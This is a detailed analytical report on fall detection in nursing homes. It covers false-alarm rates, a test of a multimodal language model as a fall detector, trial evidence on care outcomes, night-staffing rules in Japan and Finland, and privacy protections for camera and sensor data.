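Staff in the Tokyo home reported fewer than three in ten falls. Most of the 74 falls were backwards and ended on the buttocks, and Kamo and colleagues suggest that some residents had recovered their posture before anybody arrived. Three of the six residents who fell had good scores on a test of memory and thinking, so poor memory may not be the only reason falls went unreported.

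Other studies give lower figures for missed falls. *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* (Bayen, Jacquemot and colleagues, 2017) describes a small memory care pilot in which staff had neither seen nor recorded 3 of 16 falls captured on video. Several of those researchers also worked for SafelyYou. A sample of six frequent fallers in private rooms is a poor basis for estimating what staff miss elsewhere, and a sample of 16 falls is only slightly better.

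Staff also fail to report some falls they know about. *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System* compared two sets of hospital records and found that 41 of 164 falls in the patients' notes had no incident report. Falls without an injury were more likely to go unreported. In Kaldy's article, the nurse educator Leah Klusch says reports can be incomplete because the form isn't to hand, its instructions are vague, or the nurse is in a hurry or changing shifts.

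### From percentages to alarms

After the update, the Tokyo system raised 55 alerts in 145 resident-days, and 32 of them were false. A home with 60 such rooms could expect about 13 false alarms a day. Allowing only for chance, the plausible range is roughly 9 to 19 a day, and differences between residents would widen it.

The precision of 41.8% depends on how often these residents fell. They had 34 falls in 145 days, a rate of about 86 a year each. By comparison, *Dementia as a risk factor for falls and fall injuries* (2003) followed new residents of 59 Maryland nursing homes and found 4.05 falls a year among those with dementia. If 60 residents like these had the Tokyo system, a typical day would look like this:

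- real falls: 60 × 4.05 / 365 = 0.67
- falls detected: 0.67 × 0.676 = 0.45
- false alarms: 60 × 32 / 145 = 13.2
- precision: 0.45 / (0.45 + 13.2) = 3.3%

Staff would answer about 30 alarms for every fall that the system detected.

This estimate assumes that the system would detect the same share of falls and raise as many false alarms per room as it did in Tokyo. Either rate could differ. People with Parkinson's disease may make more sudden or involuntary movements than steadier residents, and residents with dementia may spend more time sitting on the floor.

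It also assumes that the Maryland figure is right, but that figure counts only falls recorded in nursing home charts and hospital summaries. If the charts contained only 29.4% of falls, as staff reports did in Tokyo, the true rate would be about 14 a year and precision would be 10%. A more recent study in aged care, *Development and internal validation of a dynamic fall risk prediction and monitoring*, found 7.76 reported falls per 1,000 resident-days, or 2.8 a year, which would put precision at 2.3%. All of these precision estimates are far below 41.8%.

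False alarms would have to drop about thirtyfold, to about one per room every four months, for half the alarms to be real at the Maryland fall rate. The Istanbul radar trial had about a tenth as many false alarms per resident-day as the Tokyo system, but only one real fall occurred during the trial, too few to estimate what share of falls the radar would detect.

A bedroom system also misses falls elsewhere in the building. *Robots in Nursing Homes* reports that 66% to 75% of falls happen in residents' rooms. At a sensitivity of 67.6% in the bedroom, the system would detect only about half of all falls in the home.

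### Asking a language model whether someone fell

In October 2026, Junca and Junca tested a way of detecting falls without training a model on falls (*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, 2026). Their prototype has a thermal camera and a microphone. When a simple program detects a sound combined with movement, or a large movement alone, it sends a short clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts video and sound. They prompt the model to report a fall only if it is very certain that an upright person collapsed onto the floor.

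The laboratory test used public recordings of six adults aged 27 to 37, filmed without sound by a sensor with only 32 by 24 pixels. The model recognised 69% of the falls, excluding those from bed, by the two people whose recordings the researchers had not used to develop the prompt. Across all six people, it raised no false alarms on 499 clips of people walking, resting or getting up from the floor. But it recognised none of the 24 falls from bed, which matter a great deal in a nursing home. At that resolution, a person lying on the bed looks much like a person lying beside it.

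The second test took place in an occupied home, not a care home. The camera recorded a bedroom with a desk that the researchers themselves used, and team members staged the falls. The researchers also tried two conventional detectors, one a rule about sudden drops in height and the other a classifier trained on the laboratory falls:

| Detector | Laboratory falls detected | Visible falls detected at home | False alarms per day at home |
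|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| Drop in height | 94% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 |

The trained classifier raised more than 14 false alarms a day from one room, but a buyer who saw only the laboratory results would choose it.

Gemini raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life, but the researchers calculate that the true rate could be as high as 1.2 a day per room. In 60 rooms that would be about 70 a day, so the result doesn't show that the model would disturb staff less than the Tokyo system. A warm body appeared in only 10% of the frames, whereas a frail resident may be in her room for most of the day. The researchers also excluded an afternoon of testing in which the model reported a fall when somebody dropped behind the bed and reappeared on all fours.

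An instruction in the prompt to treat a person who goes out of view as not having fallen caused many of the missed falls. The researchers had written it for a low camera behind a bed, but the model applied it even to people lying at the edge of the picture. Without that instruction, the model recognised 83% of the laboratory falls and all nine visible falls at home. It still raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips, but it reported both deliberate lie-downs as falls. The North Carolina raters also had difficulty with slow, intentional descents.

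The model also failed to flag any of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor, including clips from a simulated wait of about 20 minutes. The model had been asked only about a collapse. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether anyone is on the floor and for how long, though Schneider and colleagues found that general-purpose models tend to confuse a person who has fallen with one who is lying down.

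### A test protocol

A useful test starts with a fixed, written definition of a fall, with separate categories for slow descents, intercepted falls and cases the testers can't classify. The testers also fix the software version, the alarm threshold and, if the system uses a language model, the prompt. None of these may change later. A newer version can perform worse. Three successive Gemini models, given the same request, recognised 86%, then 80%, then 69% of the same laboratory falls.

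In an occupied room, a fall detector must run continuously, but many studies test on clips of a few seconds cut from around each known fall, mixed with clips of other activities. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, compared that method with continuous testing, using the same trained models and the same recordings of real falls. The winner differed between the two methods in 6 of 20 comparisons. Only continuous testing showed how often the detectors would interrupt someone. The best detector overall detected 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, or more than eight a day for each person wearing a sensor. Each recording lasted 20 minutes and contained a fall, so the rate on an ordinary day may differ.

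A detector with high specificity can still raise frequent false alarms. The detector in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* had a specificity of 99.9% but raised 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, or roughly one to four a day. Testers should therefore report false alarms per resident-day. They should also count falls that happen while the system is offline or outside its view as missed falls, since the resident has fallen whether or not the system could detect it.

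Reviewers who haven't seen the alarms or the staff reports should identify the real falls on video. Starting from incident reports, as Yang, Schonnop and colleagues (2013) did in *Development and validation of a questionnaire for analyzing real-life falls*, is a sensible way to study how people fall, but it can't reveal the falls that staff missed.

Independent review takes a lot of labor. To estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, testers need around 80 falls. At the Maryland rate, that means about four months of recording in a home with 60 residents, or some 173,000 hours of video, which is too much for reviewers to watch in full. A second detector, set to be oversensitive, could pick out every moment when a body is near the floor, and reviewers could watch those moments along with a random sample of the rest. The second detector should use a different sensor,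 because two systems that share a camera may miss the same falls. Even this shorter review intrudes on residents' privacy, because strangers watch them in their bedrooms.

The rooms and residents in the test must be new to the software. A vendor may first adjust the system in a few rooms, as the Tokyo team did, but results from those rooms should not count toward the final score. The test rooms should include shared ones, because a roommate, a curtain or a second bed can change the results.

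Results for each resident are as important as the total. If three residents fall 20, 10 and 4 times, and a system detects 19, 3 and 1 of those falls, its overall sensitivity is 67.6% (23 of 34), the same as in Tokyo, but it works well for only one of the three. In the thermal laboratory test, sensitivity ranged from 49% to 83% between individuals, all of them healthy adults under 40.

Confidence intervals should reflect these differences. One method is to draw residents at random from the test group, allowing repeats, until the sample matches the original group in size, and then recalculate the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *costream* used this method for one of its measures of false alarms. An interval based on three residents would mean little, which is a good reason to recruit dozens.

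Testers also need a confidence interval when a system raises no false alarms. By Junca and Junca's method, they would have to monitor a single room for about 17 days without a false alarm before they could put the rate below the Tokyo system's. To put it below 0.02 per resident-day, the rate in the Istanbul trial, they would need about 184 resident-days without one, which 60 rooms would supply in just over three days. Those rooms would still need a longer test, because a few days may not include a cleaner's visit, a new walking frame or a change of season.

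The published report should identify who paid for the test, who supplied the equipment, who chose the rooms and who had the right to withhold the results. Junca and Junca disclose that they founded Senecta, the company developing the prototype, and that it funded their study. They also published the laboratory labels, prompts and model answers, so others can check that part of the work. A home considering a product can ask its vendor for the same information, along with the number of residents tested and each resident's result.

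## Handling the alarms and checking whether care improves

A detector can do well in a careful test and still leave residents no better off. Its alarms help only if a carer is free to answer them and arrives before the next round would have reached the room.

### From sensor to bedside

The software scores an event and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, a person may check the alarm before a carer is notified. The carer then goes to the room and records what happened.

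How staff check an alert varies a great deal between products. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a Korean hospital system in which an alert enlarges the video of that room on a screen at the nurses' station. The nurse sees a blurred picture and decides whether to go. Looking takes seconds instead of the minutes needed to walk down the corridor, so the check saves much of the time a false alarm would waste. But somebody has to be near the screen, and a carer working alone at night may be in a bathroom with another resident.

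The threshold determines how many alarms there are to check. Suppose a home with 60 residents has 20 falls a month, and that residents, staff and visitors make 1,000 movements a day that look a little like falls. The scores of both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary movements average 0 and falls average 3. If each false alarm takes three minutes of a carer's time, the manager has these choices:

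| Threshold | Falls detected per month | Falls missed per month | False alarms per day | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 4 minutes |
| 2.5 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 19 minutes |
| 2.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 22.8 | 68 minutes |
| 1.5 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 66.8 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Each additional fall detected brings more false alarms than the last. Going from 3.0 to 2.5 adds about 38 false alarms per additional fall detected, while going from 2.0 to 1.5 adds about 720.

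The table also assumes that staff answer every alarm. If 67 false alarms a day lead them to ignore three alarms in ten, residents get prompt help after only 13.1 falls a month at the lowest threshold, compared with 13.8 at a threshold of 2.5 with every alarm answered. A more sensitive setting can therefore make residents less safe because of this effect, known as alert fatigue or alarm fatigue.

The right alarm threshold depends on how many people are on duty, which a vendor can't know in advance. A home can work out the right threshold by having carers record whether each alarm was real, false or unanswered, and how long they took to arrive. It could then set a lower threshold for a resident who can't get up alone than for one who can.

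### The South Australian trial

From March 2021 to March 2022, SA Health, South Australia's health department, tested cameras and microphones in two of its facilities: the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital and Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service. The devices covered common areas and bedrooms, but staff switched on the bedroom devices only if the resident or their guardian consented, as happened for 41 of the 57 residents, according to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*.

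The software was meant to detect falls, screams, calls for help and people who needed assistance. When it detected one of these, it sent a text message to an off-site monitoring centre, whose operators telephoned the home. Alalouff, writing in the trade publication IFSEC Insider, reports that the operators did not view footage. They could pass on an alert but could not dismiss it. A few seconds of video would probably have let them filter out many false alerts, but it would also have let strangers see into residents' bedrooms.

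SA Health and the two homes had expected up to ten false alerts a day. They received about three times as many, more than 12,000 over the year, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. With 57 residents, that is about 0.6 per resident per day, more than twice the rate of the updated Tokyo camera system. The comparison is rough because some of the South Australian alerts came from common areas.

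South Australia's trial of CCTV in aged care had problems early on. In Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2021), the health minister told members that somebody flicking a bin had triggered the sensors. The software also mistook objects, such as a coat over a chair, for people. During the trial, the technology provider turned down the microphones, added cameras to cover blind spots, corrected the software and demonstrated movements on site to train it.

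One change sharply increased false alerts. In October 2021 the trial introduced a "sit-fall" alert, which recognised crouching. Carers often drop to one knee when they help a resident to move, and the software counted this as a fall too.

Crikey (2022) reports that staff paused the alerts 18 times because there were too many. In the final months they could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one unanswered alert was for a real fall. The detector had correctly flagged that fall, but its earlier false alerts had left staff without the capacity to respond. In a survey, 70% of staff said the trial had not improved their ability to respond to safety events, and only a third said they had felt at all ready when it started.

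Alalouff reports that PwC, the consultancy that evaluated the trial, found that the system detected under 2% of actual events between July and December 2021 and 22% between January and March 2022. These figures contradict Crikey, which also says that the system accurately detected real falls and calls for help.

PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. The governments had budgeted A$785,000 and spent A$839,564, according to a later written answer in the Parliament of South Australia. The homes stopped using the equipment, though it remained on the walls.

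PwC did not assess the capability of the technology itself, and it thought the planners might have underestimated how long the software needed to adapt to an aged care home. Calibration took four months, which shortened the active part of the trial. PwC recommended more thorough testing in a realistic setting before anyone installs the system across a whole site. Northgate House's specialist role is another reason for caution about the findings, since its residents may not move or call out like those in an ordinary nursing home.

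The evaluators also noticed that furniture and clutter increased the number of alerts, and that a carer's body could block a camera's view. The system was more likely to detect residents who moved about a lot or were often loud. It would therefore be less likely to detect a quiet resident who lies still after a fall, although that resident may need it most.

Residents minded the false alerts much less than staff did. The new health minister, Chris Picton, complained that the alerts had taken staff away from the bedside, but residents were generally unconcerned and did not find the extra visits disruptive. Some took comfort from the attention, though a home that wanted to offer more company could schedule visits instead of relying on a camera's false alerts.

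### Time on the floor in six Californian homes

A fall detector that works should shorten the time people spend on the floor. Long waits can cause dehydration, pressure sores and kidney failure, and people with dementia are the least likely to call for help. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, Nickels and colleagues, 2021) measured this time in six Californian memory care facilities that used SafelyYou cameras. Of the 193 residents, 66 took part, all with dementia.

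The company introduced the system in stages. For two months the cameras recorded falls, but staff did not regularly see the footage. For the next four months, staff received recordings of falls every week. Only in the last four months did a phone call alert them as soon as the software detected someone on the floor. The number of timed falls in the middle period follows from the study's totals:

| | Baseline | Weekly video review | Live alerts |
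|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with complete timing | 26 | 86 | 141 |
| Mean minutes until staff arrived | 35.3 | 15.9 | 7.0 |
| Median minutes until staff arrived | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Mean minutes on the floor | 43.2 | 22.9 | 13.6 |
| Median minutes on the floor | 23.3 | 11.5 | 9.3 |

The study's most valuable result for frail residents was the reduction in long waits on the floor after a fall. At baseline, 8 of the 26 falls left a resident on the floor for more than an hour, compared with none of the 141 falls with live alerts.

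However, most of the improvement came before live alerts began. Mean time on the floor dropped by 20 minutes when staff started to receive weekly recordings, and by another 9 when the phone alerts started. The median time until staff arrived did not improve in that last period. This suggests that the alerts mainly prevented the longest waits, while staff already arrived within three minutes of a typical fall. Bayen and colleagues think that reviewing the footage changed how staff worked, possibly by leading them to make more safety rounds.

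The homes had no control group, so other changes over the ten months could also have contributed. The mix of falls may have changed too. The system timed 13 falls a month at baseline and 35 a month with live alerts. If the software had become better at detecting residents who sat down on the floor while a carer was nearby, those short episodes would have lowered the average time even if staff were responding no faster. Staff were already in the room for 17% of the timed falls, and just over a third of the falls graded for severity were slow, intentional descents.

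Timing began when the software detected a fall, so the results left out any fall it missed, however long the resident lay on the floor. The software also did not time falls in bathrooms, which had no cameras, or falls that happened while the Wi-Fi was down. Staff reported 350 falls in private rooms and bathrooms, and 253 falls had complete timing.

The baseline is also imprecise because it includes only 26 falls. The published confidence interval for the drop in mean time on the floor is 20.3 to 38.9 minutes, which matches a formula that assumes the times varied equally in both periods. But the standard deviations were 48.8 and 12.1 minutes, and allowing for this difference widens the interval to about 10 to 49 minutes. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 8 in 26 to none in 141, but one participant fell 49 times during the study, so a few people could have strongly influenced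 either figure.

Several of the researchers worked for SafelyYou. The team acknowledges that it did not measure illness caused by long waits, and calls for randomised trials.

In all three periods of the study, residents stayed on the floor for about seven minutes on average after the first carer arrived, often because lifting them took a second person. A faster alarm wouldn't shorten that wait, but having a second carer nearby would.

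Recordings are equally useless if nobody watches them. In the company's earlier pilot, Bayen and colleagues gave the managers of one memory care home an app for viewing recent footage. The managers hardly used it for seven weeks, because they were busy and saw little value in it. Then a camera recorded a resident lying on the floor without help for almost three hours during the day, and the managers began to review other falls.

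Video may also save residents a trip to hospital, since staff can see whether somebody hit their head. The 2021 paper cites a comparison by the same group in which emergency department visits were 72% lower, on average, among residents whose falls staff could review. Other differences between residents who had the system and those who did not may account for part of the gap.

### A randomised trial in three French homes

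A randomised trial makes such differences less likely. Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues (2025) report one called TELEHPAD in *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*. It ran in three French nursing homes between 2012 and 2017. The researchers randomly assigned 104 residents to have a monitoring system in their rooms and 109 to go without, and followed each for a year.

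The system worked only from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. When it detected a fall, it alerted carers on their computers and phones, and they could see a still image. If staff needed to know how a fall had happened, a committee could allow a geriatrician to watch the recording and adjust the resident's care plan. Quicker help can't prevent the fall that triggers an alarm, so any reduction in falls had to come from what staff did afterwards.

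Residents with the system had 0.24 serious falls a year on average, compared with 0.49 in the control group. Serious falls were those that led to injuries or other consequences, such as dehydration and pressure sores. The researchers left long waits on the floor out of this definition because they could not reliably time them in the control group. Total falls were also lower, at 1.08 a year compared with 1.58. Both differences were statistically significant.

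The calculation behind these rates weakens the result. After randomisation, the researchers excluded 31 residents from the monitored group and 18 from the control group, mostly because they had died. They report that 35 of the remaining 73 monitored residents fell, as did 60 of the remaining 91 in the control group. But they calculated the rates by dividing the number of falls by the original group sizes, 104 and 109. If they counted falls only among the residents who remained, this treats every excluded resident as someone who never fell, and more residents were excluded from the monitored group.

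Dividing by the remaining residents makes the benefit smaller. The share with at least one serious fall becomes 21 of 73 (29%) with monitoring and 36 of 91 (40%) without it, instead of 20% and 33%. This gap could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.15). The trial is still some evidence of fewer serious falls with monitoring, but much weaker evidence than the figures in its abstract.

The timing of the falls raises another doubt. Based on the published rates, monitored residents had about 20% fewer falls at night and 41% fewer during the rest of the day, when the system was mostly off. Better care plans could reduce daytime falls, but it would be odd if the plans alone reduced falls more by day than the plans and alarms together did at night. A difference in how staff counted falls could also produce this pattern.

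The staff who reported the falls knew which residents had the system. Sawadogo and colleagues suggest that carers who distrusted it may have watched the control group more closely and recorded more of their falls as a result. Many carers did distrust it. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, only 12% of the professionals said the system supported their work, and 76% would not buy it for a relative. The researchers attributed this to false alarms.

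A better trial would start monitoring in whole homes at different times, in random order, and count falls the same way before and after. One way to keep the count consistent is to run the detector silently during the control period and have independent reviewers check the recordings. This raises an ethical problem, as the Californian baseline period did, because the equipment may record somebody on the floor while nobody goes to help. Researchers could reduce the problem by keeping the silent period short and continuing the usual rounds.

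### Results from hospitals

Hospitals have produced larger studies, though their patients stay for days instead of years and the staffing is different. Lee and colleagues compared 3,002 admissions to a South Korean cancer ward before it introduced video monitoring with 3,002 similar admissions afterwards. There were 20 falls before and 17 after, or 1.29 and 1.02 per 1,000 patient-days. Four of the earlier falls and six of the later ones caused an injury. Neither difference was statistically significant.

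The study recorded too few falls to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Before adjustment for other risks, the results are compatible with anything from a 63% reduction in the rate of falls to a 41% increase. After adjustment, the estimated rate was higher with monitoring, but the difference was again not statistically significant. The ward generally did not admit people with serious cognitive or mobility problems, who make up much of a nursing home's population. One of the researchers worked for the system's developer.

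The Korean system had detected 99.7% of falls in a performance test, so the study illustrates that a high detection rate is weak evidence of benefit. The system sent alerts when people were lying or sitting on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist. For most patients on the floor, such an alert comes too late to prevent the fall. Lee and colleagues recommend detecting risky behaviour earlier, such as attempts to climb over a bed rail.

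Earlier warnings have not reliably prevented falls either. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* combined four hospital studies with a total of 29,789 patients. Most of the studies tested bed or chair sensors. Of the patients with sensors, 3% fell, compared with 2.4% of the others, and the pooled risk was 19% higher with sensors. A bed alarm may sound when the patient is already standing and the nearest nurse is two rooms away. These results are a good reason not to assume that sensors prevent falls in nursing homes, though they don't show that sensors cause them.

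### Fewer rounds or fewer carers

Monitoring could also help by replacing routine checks. A carer who opens a door at night to see whether a resident is asleep may wake them. With bed sensors, staff can check from a screen instead, which *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* calls a virtual bed check. *Comparison of the Mental Burden on Nursing Care Providers* describes a Tokyo home with sensor mats in 40 private rooms, where carers looked at a monitor to see whether a resident was awake before going in.

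The time saved can go to more care for residents or to employing fewer staff. Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026), in *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?*, found signs of both. Staff in Finnish assisted living units recorded how they spent their shifts for a week in 2024. In units with night-time monitoring, each carer spent 45 minutes more per night shift on direct care than in units without it, after adjustment for other differences. The confidence interval was wide, from about 10 to 81 minutes. Units with monitoring also had fewer carers at night, about half a carer fewer in a typical unit with 24 residents.

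Residents don't necessarily receive more care when each carer provides more. Suppose a unit cuts its night staff from 1.5 carers to one, and the remaining carer gives 45 minutes more direct care than before. If each carer previously gave 90 minutes, the total stays at 135 minutes (1.5 × 90 before, 90 + 45 after). If each gave 180, the total drops from 270 to 225. Direct care took up about half of working time in these units across all shifts, so the second case is probably closer, although nights may be quieter.

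The study also can't show that monitoring caused either difference. When fewer carers are on duty, each has more residents to help, which could explain the extra 45 minutes even if the sensors had no effect. The units with monitoring were also more often private, and their residents tended to need slightly less help.

In a survey, carers from the Finnish units said that monitoring spared them unnecessary visits and made them feel safer because they knew who was moving about. They also said that residents slept better. Other carers complained that alarms came late and that devices reacted to the slightest movement. The researchers did not measure residents' sleep, so the evidence that it improved comes only from carers' observations.

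Finnish law requires at least 0.60 staff per resident, and units required to have more can lower their level by up to 0.04 if they use technology that could replace care work. Väisänen and colleagues warn that enough people must still be present to help after a fall, and that small units have hardly any night staff to cut.

Japan has gone further and relaxed its night staffing rules for homes with night-time monitoring. The change applied to conventional special nursing homes in 2021 and was extended in 2024 to geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation and medical care. A health facility that normally needs at least two people at night can operate with 1.6, according to a summary from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. This figure is an average, so over a ten-hour night a facility could have two carers for six hours and one for four.

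The conditions are stricter than that number suggests. Under the 2024 notice from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, a home must:

- put a sensor that detects residents getting out of bed in every room, and give all night staff earpieces and devices that continuously receive its data;
- set up a committee that includes night staff, and try the arrangement for at least three months at normal staffing levels;
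- keep individual rounds for residents who need them, instead of abolishing rounds across the board;
- check during the trial that staff are not under more strain and can take their breaks, and analyse any accidents or near misses linked to the equipment;
- name people who can reach the home within about 30 minutes in an emergency.

At least one carer must be on duty at all times, or two in a conventional special nursing home with 61 or more residents. The committee must continue to meet at least every three months after the home has reduced its staff.

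The three-month trial is a sensible safeguard because night staff can discover frequent false alarms while they still have enough colleagues to cope. But some problems may appear only after staffing is reduced from two carers to one. For example, a resident who falls and needs two people to lift them could then wait half an hour for somebody to drive in.

Japan also pays homes to adopt technology. *介護ロボットやICT等のテクノロジーの活用促進* sets out a supplement of 10 fee units a month, each worth roughly ¥10, for homes that use at least one such device and submit data on its effects. The supplement rises to 100 units if a home uses several devices, reorganises its staff's duties and has data confirming an improvement, which gives managers a reason to measure results.

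According to 福祉新聞's *介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を 財政審が建議* (2026), an advisory council to Japan's finance minister said in November 2026 that national surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and either productivity or wages. The council blamed the payment rules, under which homes that cut staff after installing technology can lose supplements that reward higher staffing. This may help explain why so few Japanese homes with monitoring have reduced their night staff. The council wants the government to reduce those supplements and loosen their conditions. That would remove one of the main reasons homes have kept their staff, before anyone has shown that residents would be equally safe with fewer.

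Reports of savings from individual homes are more positive. Economic Information Daily describes a home in Huzhou, China, that replaced manual patrols with sensors and saved about 100,000 yuan a year in management costs. The article doesn't compare falls or waiting times before and after the change, so it is unclear whether part of the saving came from worse care for residents.

Japan may soon reduce night staffing in dementia group homes as well. In autumn 2026 the health ministry proposed letting one night worker cover two adjacent units on the same floor if the home meets safety conditions, according to 介護ニュースJoint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も*. Some members of the ministry's advisory council objected. A single worker could receive alarms from both units but would still have to choose which resident to help first.

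## Limiting what is recorded, kept and shared

A single alert from a resident's bedroom may leave copies on the sensor, the home's server, the vendor's computers and several phones. To limit the data, a home has to find out where each copy is, who can open it and when it is deleted.

### From the bedroom to the archive

Monitoring products differ in how they share information and with whom. *Deployment of assistive living technology in a nursing home environment* describes a system that detects night-time wandering with bed and ceiling sensors and notifies carers on their smartphones and on a nursing console. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* describes Sensara, a set of eight wireless sensors with a phone app that gives both professional and family carers a list of events and long-term trends.

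A camera system with all these features would involve seven places:

| Place | Who can see the data | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | Anyone in the room | Where the sensor points, and an off switch |
| Sensor | A technician who can log in to it | On-device processing, low resolution, rapid overwriting |
| Home's server | Managers and IT staff | Event-only clips, encryption, deletion times, access logs |
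| Vendor's computers | Engineers, support staff and sometimes a cloud company | A contract that allows only alerts and fault reports |
| Staff phone | Carers on duty, and anyone who sees the screen | Silhouettes or skeletons, and automatic log-out |
| Family app | Relatives, and anyone who borrows their phone | Summaries instead of live data |
| Archive and backups | Managers, and later perhaps lawyers or researchers | Deletion times that also apply to backups |

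On-device processing means analysing data inside the sensor, so that images need not leave the room. It is the most effective of these measures because there is no copy to steal. But a device that analyses images itself may still upload them. A depth camera that sends five uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel images a second, at two bytes per pixel, produces about 265 gigabytes a day, whereas a text alert takes up less than a kilobyte. The traffic counter on the home's router will show the difference, although an occasional short clip would be harder to spot.

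Low-resolution sensors also limit what is recorded in the first place. According to *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022), cheap thermal sensors typically have between 8 by 8 and 24 by 32 pixels. An 8 by 8 image has too little detail to show a recognizable face, so a thief could not recover one from it.

Blurring and silhouettes protect the stored data only if the software applies them before it saves the picture. In *I Don’t Want to Become a Number*, Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024) describe testing a video system at an Italian assistive technology centre. The system can blur or pixelate a person, replace them with an avatar or remove them from the picture. It builds on the idea that protection should depend on who is looking, what the person is doing, whether they are undressed and whether there is an emergency. A resident might let a nurse see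 the real picture after a fall but let her son see only an avatar. To offer that choice, the system has to keep the unfiltered picture for at least a short time, and somebody with enough access could open it.

Encryption scrambles data so that only people with the key can read it. It protects recordings if a server is stolen, but it doesn't stop a manager with access from looking at clips out of curiosity. A vendor that holds the key can look too. Access logs discourage this by recording who opened what, provided that each carer has a separate login and somebody reads the logs.

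### Skeletons and masks in the Toronto unit

Hiding people's appearance would not be worthwhile if it made the software miss events. Mishra, Iaboni and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *Privacy-Protecting Behaviours of Risk Detection in People with Dementia using Videos*, with footage from the Toronto dementia unit. They used the episodes of one participant, filmed by one hallway camera. They trained the software on about 21 hours of ordinary activity and tested it on about nine hours of footage, which included 22.55 minutes of agitation or aggression.

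The team trained autoencoders on three versions of the footage: ordinary video, video with a skeleton in place of each person, and video with each person's body covered by a mask. One type of model analysed movement across frames and the other analysed each frame separately. The team also tried removing the background. The table gives the AUROC for each combination, using the better of two programs for extracting skeletons:

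| Version of the video | Movement model | Frame-by-frame model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | 0.791 | 0.822 |
| Skeletons, background kept | 0.807 | 0.812 |
| Masks, background kept | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Skeletons, background removed | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Masks, background removed | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The paper's abstract gives scores of 0.807 for skeletons and 0.823 for masks, while ordinary video scored 0.822. However, the skeleton score comes from the movement model, which scored only 0.791 on ordinary video. Skeletons did slightly better than ordinary video in that model and slightly worse in the other, while masks made almost no difference in either.

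Differences this small could easily be chance. The 22.55 minutes contain about 270 five-second windows. Even if those windows were independent, each score would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.03, and windows from the same outburst are not independent. AUROC also differed widely between residents in the team's later study. Masking people in one corridor therefore did no obvious harm to the detection of one resident's outbursts in the 2022 test, but masks may not work equally well for other residents or in bedrooms.

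The team also shrank every version of the video, including the ordinary one, to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels before giving it to the models, so there was little detail left for a mask to hide. Masking might reduce accuracy more for software that needs a sharper picture, for example to recognise a spoon.

Removing the background reduced accuracy, especially when masks were used. Mishra and colleagues explain that the software then has no information about objects, such as a door that a resident is banging. In a bedroom, the background would include letters, photographs and perhaps a commode, so a home may have to choose between hiding them and detecting more episodes.

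The researchers made the skeletons from ordinary recordings, so the identifiable video still existed. They point out that some cameras, such as the Sentinare 2, extract skeletons directly and so don't need to store the video.

### Why hiding faces does not make people anonymous

Data is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably link it to a person. Software can tell people apart by their height, build and movement as well as by their faces.

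In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained software to recognise 40 people from their skeletons alone. When tested on recordings from a different camera angle, it identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The training and test recordings showed the same performances, filmed simultaneously, which makes the task easier than recognising somebody on another day. In a separate test on people not in its training data, the software identified gender correctly 87% of the time. Half the people in the dataset used for that test were aged 64 to 88.

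Moon and colleagues then trained a second network to move the joints slightly, so that software could still recognise the action but not the person. This greatly reduced identification and had little effect on recognising actions. But they tested identification with a classifier trained on unaltered skeletons, and one trained on altered skeletons might identify more people.

Depth images taken from above hide most faces but can still identify people. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification* (Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas, 2026) reports a contest based on recordings of 86 people walking a short course under four cameras. With depth images alone, the best entry's first match was right 98.9% of the time, while the median entry's was right 30.6% of the time. The test set was fairly small, and the participants probably wore the same clothes in both directions. For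 now, the privacy that overhead depth images offer depends partly on the skill of whoever obtains them.

About one second of radar data can be enough to identify a person. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gait*, recorded 11 volunteers as they walked, sat, lay down and got up in a conference room. Their system identified the right person 68% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. When the researchers supplied the system with the correct activity, accuracy was 81% for the movement from sitting to lying but 63% for standing and walking. Getting into bed may therefore identify a resident better than walking across the room. All the volunteers followed the same script in front of a fixed radar, so accuracy would probably be lower in a cluttered bedroom, but a bedroom also has far fewer regular occupants to tell apart.

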